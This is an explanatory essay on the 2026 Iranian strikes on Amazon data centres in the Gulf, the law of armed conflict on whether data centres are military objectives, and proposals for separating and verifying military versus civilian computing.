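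The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting damaged them further, according to the copy of AWS's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Two of the three availability zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, and one zone in Bahrain lost power. People across the region lost access to banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery apps. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported that AWS's main storage service began accepting new data again before it could reliably return what customers had already stored.

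The distance between zones gave little protection because Iran damaged several sites at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure of the usual backup arrangements to this simultaneous damage. AWS told customers to move to other regions. Some Gulf governments couldn't, because their own laws required sensitive public data to stay in the country, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026).

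According to Just Security, Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centres to find out how they helped the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. On 11 March Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guard, published a list of 29 further technology targets in the region, including sites of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

By then, US and Israeli forces had also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. A CNN report in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), mentions only one.

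A few days before a truce began on 8 April, a Guard general published satellite images of Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The truce didn't last, and around 21 July the Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahrain confirmed intercepting attacks but didn't specify what they might have hit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. Satellite images showed extensive damage at the AWS site, though some of it may date from March.

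The Guard gave two reasons for the July attack. One was retaliation for US strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The other was that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Only the second reason bears on whether the data centre was a military target.

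In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from copies they could still reach.

### What is known about military use of the sites

The US military buys services from AWS under the joint cloud contract and runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Press reports said American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in Iran.

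Responsible Statecraft asserts that the cloud behind Gulf banking was also processing targeting data, an inference from Claude's presence on AWS. But knowing that a model runs on AWS doesn't show which data centres it runs in, and AWS has more than 900 of them in over 50 countries, by Moffet and Travers's count.

The US military probably didn't store data at the Gulf sites, because they weren't on US bases and the American rule on data location would have required special approval. AI work is somewhat more plausible, because distant data centres add delay and commanders sometimes need results quickly. The Just Security analysis finds no public evidence of either use. The US military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. When CNN reported on the second Bahrain attack in August, it still cited Amazon's contracts and Iran's statement, but no record or witness of military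 work at the site.

The debate has mostly been about American use, but the Emirates and Bahrain became parties to the conflict when Iran attacked them. If Emirati forces had kept air defence data in AWS's local region, the building might have been a lawful target even without American involvement. The Pentagon's location rule doesn't bind them, and it isn't publicly known whether they used the sites either.

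What Iran knew also matters. RUSI considers it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel ran military work there. It suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs, disrupt daily life and perhaps see whether any military systems failed.

### The legal test, step by step

The usual definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined it, but the same definition binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

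- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Every object is either a military objective or civilian. Anyone applying the definition of a military objective should also consult *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which the International Committee of the Red Cross published on 1 December. Attacks on data centres are no longer confined to the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine have carried them out too, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the two states' justifications.

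**Use or purpose.** A commander considering a strike on a commercial data centre would first ask what the enemy's forces do there now (its use) or intend to do there (its purpose). Past use isn't enough to make it a target. Amazon's data centre in Indiana was used in building Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that this history wouldn't make the site a target, but that currently training a model there for military operations could.

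Moffet and Travers suggest that a data centre inside a secure military area might qualify as a lawful target partly because of its location. Lawyers disagree about how to treat civilian buildings on a base, so the Army's planned site at Fort Bliss could raise this problem even for halls that do only commercial work.

A data centre used to store military intelligence, plan operations or run AI for weapons would clearly make an "effective contribution" to military action, but one that held only the personnel files of the Army's civilian park rangers would not. The threshold is fairly low, though experts disagree about where it lies. Under the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, the contribution need not be direct or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association wanted a close link between the object and the fighting. A payroll system for soldiers might therefore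 qualify under the manual but not under the study group's standard.

For an advantage to be definite, the commander must expect a concrete benefit, though it may come later. Backups make this harder to judge, because if the enemy keeps a second copy of its files in another country, destroying the first may only slow it down for an hour. The Just Security analysis still counts that delay as a definite advantage, but its small size matters when the commander weighs it against civilian harm. One could argue that an enemy with perfect backups loses nothing, so the advantage is hypothetical.

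On the prevailing view, a commander who is unsure whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Under the American manual, commanders are likewise to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Certainty is rare in war, so in practice a commander considers how likely the military use is, how valuable the target would be and how badly a mistake would harm civilians.

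Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, stresses that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. Iran said it attacked the centres to find out what they did, which reverses that order. If RUSI is right about what Iran knew, the presumption of civilian status should have protected the sites, even if a military server were later found in the ruins.

Experts differ on how firmly to judge the March strikes. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. The Just Security analysis concludes that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that the public evidence doesn't allow a definite judgment. The second position seems safer because Iran may have had intelligence it didn't publish, though its public explanation didn't suggest that it had.

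### Why a contract with Amazon is not enough

The test for a lawful military target applies to a particular building, so a company's military contract does not by itself make its data centres lawful targets. Otherwise, a Pentagon contract with AWS would make every AWS data centre in the world a lawful target, including those that serve only shops and hospitals. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

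A contract that named a site and required the provider to host targeting software there from next June would still be strong evidence of the site's purpose. The joint cloud contract covers four companies and many regions, so it proves very little about any one hall. Iran's July statement about Amazon is similarly weak evidence about any one hall.

Dedicated regions are much easier to judge. The Intercept reports that the data centres for Microsoft's two Defense-only regions are in Des Moines, Iowa, and northern Virginia. Kalpouzos said that a centre used "solely or primarily" for military applications is targetable. An enemy of the United States would have little reason to doubt that these regions are for military use, though it would still have to find the right buildings.

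### Two views of a shared building

Once part of a data centre meets the test, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. They disagree about how the law treats the civilian servers inside. This matters because the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

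The United States and Israel hold that an indivisible object is military in its entirety, so an attacker need not weigh damage to its civilian parts. The ICRC holds that the attacker must weigh that damage and try to limit it. The Just Security analysis calls the ICRC's view "widely accepted" too.

Suppose an enemy's military uses 100 of the 1,000 servers in a hall to store intelligence, and banks, shops and a hospital use the other 900. A missile would start a fire that destroys all of them. Both groups have backups in another country, so the military would lose access to its files for a few hours.

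| What the commander weighs | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| 900 civilian servers | No | Yes |
| Technicians inside and buildings nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Patients who would foreseeably die because the hospital loses its records | Yes | Yes |
| Bank customers who can't pay for a taxi | No, mere inconvenience | No, mere inconvenience |
| A cyberattack that disables only the military servers | Not required just to spare the civilian servers | Required if feasible |
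| Probable result if nobody is inside or nearby and the hospital has its backups | Lawful | Unlawful |

The last row is a judgment, because no formula converts servers into military advantage. But on the ICRC's view, it would be hard to defend destroying nine civilian servers for every military one to cause a delay of a few hours. On the American view, there is almost nothing to weigh against the military advantage, however small.

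The strike might be lawful on both views if the 100 servers run software that is guiding drones and the enemy has no spare chips elsewhere, because the military advantage would then be large. If the civilians have no backups, the result depends partly on whether data is itself an "object". On the ICRC's view, lawyers who treat data as an object would include the lost records in the harm, while others would count only the broken machines and any physical harm that followed. The law is also unsettled on whether losing a working service counts as damage when nobody gets hurt.

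Moffet and Travers would object to the strike before weighing its military advantage. They think an attack on a mostly civilian data centre risks being indiscriminate because a bomb can't hit only the 100 military servers among 1,000. They rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which treats an attack on a mostly civilian server centre as indiscriminate if a narrower cyberattack could have reached the military machines.

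The American view is workable because an attacker can rarely tell which servers are civilian. But it makes the military share irrelevant once the building has passed the test. A hall with 1% military servers would be treated like one with 99%, and an army could remove the other tenants' protection by renting a single rack. The United States also has a lot to lose from this view, because about 45% of the world's data centres are on American soil and the Pentagon allows some of its work to run in ordinary commercial regions.

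The way the provider separates its customers could also affect the result. In the ICRC's view, the commander must consider servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian. If the military reserves 100 of the 1,000 machines, there are 900 such servers. If the same work runs in virtual machines spread over all 1,000, there may be none. Logical separation might therefore keep a bank's data safe from a military customer but weaken the bank's claim to legal protection from attack.

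Secrecy about who uses a data centre should protect it while an attacker is deciding whether it is a military target at all. But the same secrecy puts civilians at greater risk when the attacker weighs the harm, because attackers have to consider only the effects they can foresee. A commander who doesn't know that a hospital depends on the data centre can't easily foresee the deaths of its patients.

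### The defender's duty to keep civilians apart

Under customary law, each party to a conflict, including one whose military has moved into a civilian data centre, must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Even if that party fails to do so, the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

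The Just Security analysis describes three ways to comply, from strictest to loosest:

- The military can stay out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea has a separate Defense Integrated Data Center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.
- It can rent from a commercial provider but keep its classified work physically apart, for instance in the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon.
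- If it has to share, it can avoid sites that support critical civilian services such as health care and banking.

Moffet and Travers think states should aim for full physical separation of military and civilian computing. They compare a military cloud in a civilian data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Buzatu would accept strict compartments where physical separation isn't feasible, and proposes talks among governments, companies and civil society on how the law applies to military AI in private clouds. Compartments could protect civilian data during a cyberattack, but would offer little protection from a fire.

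Separate machines, as in DISA's level 5 rules, aren't enough to protect civilians from an attack, because a missile would hit everything in the hall. The military needs another building, preferably far enough away that a near miss like the one in Bahrain does no harm.

The duty covers only what is feasible, and governments can take cost and military success into account. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power and storage that state data centres can't provide. Buzatu acknowledges that commercial providers can often offer better systems sooner. A small country might reasonably conclude that it can't afford a second set of AI chips. That argument is weaker for the United States, which plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on its own military data centres.

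It is also uncertain who has to act. If an American unit rented servers in Dubai, the duty might fall on the United States as the user, on the United Arab Emirates as the host, or on both. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises this question and also asks whether feasible precautions require strict physical separation. The ICRC wants states to agree on practical measures for civilian data centres with military users. The Record reported that it has also urged technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services, though companies with large defence contracts are unlikely to want to do so.

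Timing makes the duty harder to meet, because an army can move files in an afternoon but a new data centre takes years to build. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians when a war starts. A government that waits until the first drone attack will probably have only the third option left.

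### Marking what is protected

If separating military and civilian computing is too expensive, a state could at least mark what an enemy should spare. Armies already recognise the red cross on hospitals and ambulances. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" They have no marking for civilian data either.

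The best-developed idea is the ICRC's proposal for a digital red cross to mark medical and humanitarian systems. A hospital would attach a signed electronic marker to its servers or network addresses, and a military hacker's software could check for it before causing damage. This could work well if the hacker is careful. But a drone pilot couldn't see the marker, and couldn't spare the hospital's virtual machine when bombing the hall that houses it. Protecting the hospital's systems from bombs would require marking the whole building, which makes sense only if the military doesn't use it.

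Marking data centres as civilian would require inspections. Someone would have to pay for them, and the inspectors would need access to records that providers and customers keep secret for good reasons. An army could also hide its servers in a marked building, and after one such case an enemy might ignore all the marks. Even an accurate mark could become wrong within minutes if the provider assigned an unused server to a military customer.

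Marking the civilian sites also helps an enemy identify the military ones. If an enemy knows that two of a city's ten similar data centres do military work, but not which two, marking the other eight would reveal them.

| Civilian sites with a mark | Sites without a mark | Chance that an unmarked site is military |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% |
| 3 of 8 | 7 | 29% |
| All 8 | 2 | 100% |

If every civilian site is marked, the enemy can work out which sites to target. This may be the best result for the civilians, since an enemy that obeys the law would leave their eight buildings alone. The military could no longer hide among the civilian sites, so it would probably oppose the scheme. Full physical separation causes the same problem if the enemy can recognise the military building.

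Partial marking is a possible compromise. If only the three sites that support hospitals and water supplies were marked, an unmarked site would still more likely be civilian than military, and the presumption of civilian status should continue to protect it. The military would reveal little. But the other five civilian sites would be slightly more at risk, because an enemy willing to guess would have fewer buildings to choose from.

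All of this assumes an enemy that wants to spare civilians. If RUSI is right that Iran partly wanted to cause economic damage and disrupt daily life, marks on the Gulf's data centres might have shown it which buildings to hit.

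## Designing a separation that outsiders could verify

A mark on a civilian data centre is of little use unless an enemy can check, before a war starts, that the centre is civilian. Two rival states could try to arrange this in peacetime. Each would declare which of its data centres are military, keep the rest civilian and let the other side check.

No two states have an agreement to keep military and civilian computing separate. The closest research is on verifying agreements about AI, mostly limits on training powerful models. The proposed tools can show how much computing a site does, and sometimes exactly what it computes. A separation agreement also depends on who the computing is for, which is harder to check.

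### What each state would have to do

The first step is for each state to give the other a list of where its data centres are, which ones are military and how many AI chips they hold. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a "Hardware Inventory Report" that would also cover servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Companies would submit it in confidence to a central body. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because no such body exists.

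*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a list of sites helps even if it contains lies, because inspectors then need to find only one discrepancy. But the states have to decide how large a site must be to go on the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit would probably affect many universities and small companies.

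The states also have to decide what to count. Most proposals cover only AI chips. Unit 8200's archive of phone calls mostly used storage, so a list of AI chips might not have revealed it.

The second job is to keep military and civilian sites apart. The military would need its own buildings, with their own power meters, network links and management plane, because a provider can reassign reserved servers in a shared region within minutes, without anyone entering the hall. Each state would have to give notice before moving chips between military and civilian sites. The agreement would also need a rule for contractors and agencies like the CIA, or each state would classify them as it liked.

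Each state must then admit inspectors, mostly to its civilian sites, where military work would break the agreement. Inspectors would need to enter military sites only if the agreement also limited how much computing a military may have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a shared system to monitor the computing that countries use to develop military AI. Such a system would require access to military sites.

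The last and hardest job is to show that the civilian sites stay civilian. A state needs evidence about all the chips all the time to prove that nobody ever does military work at a data centre, whereas it can easily prove that the site is capable of such work by doing some there. Its rival will also want to know that the list includes every data centre.

### Which tools are ready

Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could do this immediately, but that the vast majority of the other approaches they studied need years of research first.

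Cloud providers already keep billing and usage records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 tools by readiness and put these records in the top category, along with inspections. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they don't cover machines that a government runs itself.

Power meters are good enough for rough checks. They can show that a site is running a heavy workload, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari also describes software that analyses power, network traffic and chip activity together, and that has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to fool it. Even if it passed such a test, it might not be able to tell a military AI model from a civilian one.

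Network monitoring needs more development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to do it at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world:

1. A monitoring device records the time and a "fingerprint" of all the data that goes in or out. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data later, the code will no longer match.
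2. The operator declares what work the data centre did and keeps the records.
3. When inspectors ask about a particular period, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints.

If everything matches, the inspectors can be fairly confident that the operator ran only the declared work. The method doesn't show whether that work was allowed.

The operator won't want to show its records to a rival's inspectors, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard. The operator would send in its records encrypted, a program that both sides had approved would test them, and only the result would come out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

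Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved from a civilian hall to the military building next door.

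Chips that measure their own work are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If chip companies started in December 2026, the chips would reach wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Usable now |
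| Billing and usage records | Which account used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, if the provider is honest |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard a site is working | Usable now |
| Location reports from chips | The general area a chip is in | Needs engineering |
| Network fingerprints | Whether the declared work accounts for the traffic | Needs development and installation |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret records meet an agreed rule | Needs building |
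| Chips that measure their own work | How much computing each chip has done | Needs years of research |

None of these tools shows directly whether work is military. The billing records come closest, because they at least name a customer.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining technical methods with whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which need less preparation than the technical ones. Harack and colleagues give the example of a cheat who has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, and so only a 1% chance of evading both. This assumes that the checks are independent. An operator who controls the whole building may be able to defeat both in the same way, so the real figure would probably be higher.

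Researchers seem to disagree about how soon such verification could work. Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues say that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. Much of the difference is probably about access, because the draft gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips from the start. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. A state is much more likely to grant that access at a commercial data centre than inside a military base.

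### Why AI data centres should stay off military bases

Harack and colleagues, and also Scher and Thiergart, propose that AI data centres not share sites with sensitive military facilities. An inspector walking through a data centre sees racks and cables and learns little that is secret, but might learn a great deal by walking past advanced weapons. If the two are on one site, the host has a good reason to refuse the visit, and the inspecting state can't tell whether the host is protecting the weapons or hiding something in the data centre.

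Scher and Thiergart rate the rule as highly feasible within one to two years. Harack and colleagues accept that some closeness may be inevitable, but call separate sites one of the most straightforward ways to make AI hardware easier to inspect. A state can follow this advice on its own, before any agreement exists.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computing. If ordinary servers in the same building draw a lot of power, it is much harder to infer from the building's power meter what the AI chips are doing.

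The US Army's leases would make separation harder to verify. The Fort Bliss site would be mostly commercial, with a secure portion for the military, and it isn't obvious how the United States would declare it. If it called the whole site military, a huge amount of commercial computing would count as military. If it called the site civilian, the secure portion would break the agreement. If it split the site in two, foreign inspectors would have to come onto Army land to check the boundary, perhaps for the rest of a 50-year lease.

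A data centre that did no military work could give the Army nearly everything it wants from these leases, including a more reliable power supply. Metering would need some care if one plant supplied both the base and the data centre, because a meter at the plant would show only their combined consumption.

The Air Force's plan to redraw base perimeters would help more. Inspectors could then reach a commercial data centre through its own gate without passing through a base. If the data centre also had its own meter and network connection, it could reasonably count as civilian, even on land the Air Force owns. Developers can arrange these features cheaply during planning, but adding them later would be expensive.

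### What a check of 60 racks can find

Inspectors can't examine every rack in a large data centre, so they would choose some at random. Suppose a civilian site has 1,000 racks, the operator secretly uses 50 of them for military work, and the inspectors check 60.

If 5% of a site's racks are misused and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they find no misused racks is 0.95^60, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the site makes little difference, and checking 60 racks would work almost as well at a site with 10,000. The share of misused racks matters much more. If it were 1%, checking 60 racks would find a misused one only 45% of the time, and the inspectors would need to check about 300 to get back to 95%.

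Inspecting racks can reveal military work only if the racks are still doing it when the inspectors arrive. A provider can use software to move the work to another site while the inspectors are still travelling or waiting to be admitted. If it moves everything before they reach the hall, they will find no military work, however many racks they check.

The inspectors must also be able to recognise military work. Examining a server rack won't tell them what it is being used for, and even knowing which program is running might not show whom the work is for.

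| Misused racks during the visit | Chance of recognising a misused rack | Chance of finding at least one in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 78% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 100% | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 6% |
| None, because the operator moved the work | Any | 0% |

False alarms would also be a problem. If a test flagged 5% of compliant racks, inspectors who checked 60 racks at a fully compliant site would get at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. The host would soon stop taking their accusations seriously.

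The inspectors could deal with moved work by checking what the racks had done in the past. Every hour, the operator would record what each rack was doing and give the inspectors a fingerprint of the record. At the end of the month, the inspectors would choose 60 of these rack-hours at random and ask to see the full records. By then the operator couldn't move the work or rewrite the records. Harack and colleagues suggest the same order for checking an AI model's answers, with the operator committing to its records before the inspectors choose which to test.

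This would also catch short bursts of misuse. If an operator used the whole site for military work for 36 hours in a 30-day month, 5% of the rack-hours would be military, and the chance of finding at least one of them would again be about 95%. But the method works only if the records are true when the operator makes them, so inspectors would still need network devices or other sensors on site. They would also still have to recognise military work from the records.

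Visits alone would be much weaker. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If a data centre did military work one day in ten, three surprise visits a year would have a 27% chance of falling on at least one of those days, and seven would have a 52% chance.

### What nuclear inspectors can measure

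States already separate civilian nuclear plants from military ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian ones. India's nuclear weapons program and civilian power industry overlapped. In its 2006 separation plan, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent IAEA inspection and kept the other eight outside. It also kept the right to decide which future reactors would be civilian.

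The United States has a looser arrangement. As a recognised nuclear weapon state, it didn't have to accept inspections, but it offered to open its nuclear facilities except those with direct national security significance. It gives the IAEA a list of these facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The arrangement doesn't limit the American weapons programme. The offer was partly meant to reassure other countries that American companies would face the same burdens as theirs.

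Much of India's plan for separating its civilian and military nuclear sites would work for data centres. The state would decide which sites are military and keep inspectors out of them, so inspectors would only have to confirm that the civilian sites are what the state says they are. India's promise of permanent inspection would also be worth copying, because otherwise a state could build up a large "civilian" site and reclassify it in a crisis.

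Some of the inspectors' methods would also carry over. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors check a data centre's design for secret rooms and watch the exits while colleagues search for undeclared chips. It also suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that an operator can't always say that the chips inspectors want to see have just left.

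The main difference is what inspectors can measure. Suppose a nuclear plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 85 kg, the operator has to explain where the missing 5 kg went. Anyone who wants to use the plutonium in a bomb has to remove it from the plant, which leaves a gap in the accounts.

The same sum works for chips but proves much less. A data centre that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and ships out 200 should have 10,300. Inspectors may find that many even if every chip did military work the previous weekend. The count shows that no other chips were removed, but the military needs only a cloud account to use the chips where they are.

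Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory may find particles on it from work that ended long before. A chip can switch between civilian and military work in seconds, and nothing on the chip will show it. The only evidence is a record made at the time, so a data centre agreement would have to rely much more on continuous monitoring than a nuclear one does.

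### Secrets, keys and hidden sites

Militaries will object that a list of their data centres would give enemies a list of targets. To address this, Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal each container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location, where it would keep sending monitoring data. They call the idea "highly speculative". The signals might reveal the location, and the owner would have to bring the container back whenever something inside needed repair.

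A separation agreement could avoid most of this by leaving the military sites closed, as the nuclear arrangements do. Some of it would remain, because a full list of civilian sites would reveal the military ones by elimination, as would marking every civilian site.

Companies have secrets too. A full count of Google's chips would interest its competitors, and its models and code are far more valuable. Confidential reports would protect the chip count fairly well. The neutral data centre is supposed to protect the models and code, but until someone builds one, inspectors would see either more than the company can safely reveal or too little to verify the separation.

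Customer-held encryption keys are a harder problem, because the provider can't decrypt the work even if it wants to cooperate. A bank doesn't want to show its records to a foreign government. The states could agree to count any work that a customer refused to decrypt as military, but this would misclassify the work of a cautious bank.

A better approach would be to treat the unopened work as an upper limit on military work. If customers opened 80% of the work at a 100-megawatt site, military work could account for at most the other 20%, or 20 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 20,000 H100s. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the other side fears. It would matter little to a state worried about a rival's total capacity, but a great deal to one worried about a single targeting system.

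Small and hidden sites are probably the biggest gap in outside verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites quickly become much harder to find. In one test on satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

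Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be easier to follow the chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and check that it arrived at a declared site. This wouldn't help with chips already sold. Of 20.2 million AI chips in one dataset, researchers could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those are presumably in ordinary use, but a state that wanted a hidden military site would need only a small fraction of them.

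Records from the chips can't close these gaps alone. Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to its hardware may be able to defeat any controls built into it.

### Measures that need less trust

States that can't agree on all of these measures could still adopt some of them. The easiest is to build new military and commercial data centres on separate sites, which requires no treaty or inspectors. Separate sites would keep the option of inspections open and would also protect civilians if war broke out before inspections were agreed.

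Researchers could build a public database of data centres without asking any government. Krawec proposes a similar database for AI, modelled on the system the IAEA uses to collect news reports, company announcements and scientific papers, and rates it as one of the most practical ideas. The database wouldn't show who uses a site, but if states later exchanged lists of their data centres, each could check the other's list against it.

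Cloud companies could report how much computing they sell to the military. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would add up each customer's use from billing records and usage logs. It suggests them for checking limits on foreign cloud providers, but the sum would be the same for a defence ministry:

Computing done = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

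For example, 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (roughly that of an H100), would do about 10^24 operations in 30 days if they ran at 40% of that speed. That is the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for training a single AI model.

An auditor could add up the computing used by all defence accounts and give the other state one total every three months, without revealing files, programs or locations. A military could still evade the audit by renting through an ordinary company or using its own machines, and cloud companies would have to share information to catch a customer who spread work among several of them. Even so, the total would give the other state more information than any outside observer has now.

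An agreement could also start with exemptions. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might keep a limited number of sites or jobs out of some checks, and the limit could shrink as trust grew. If a state asked to exempt 5 of its 100 large data centres, its rival would learn roughly how much computing the state wanted to keep secret, but not what it was for.

Finally, a state could open only a few civilian sites to inspection, such as those that keep hospital records and process payments. It would promise that no defence ministry or defence contractor had an account there, and inspectors from a third country would check the customer list, the cameras and the network connection. This would not cover the state's other data centres, and a front company might still get an account. But the military would have little reason to cheat at these sites if it had plenty of computing elsewhere,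 and a mistaken attack on them would do civilians the most harm.
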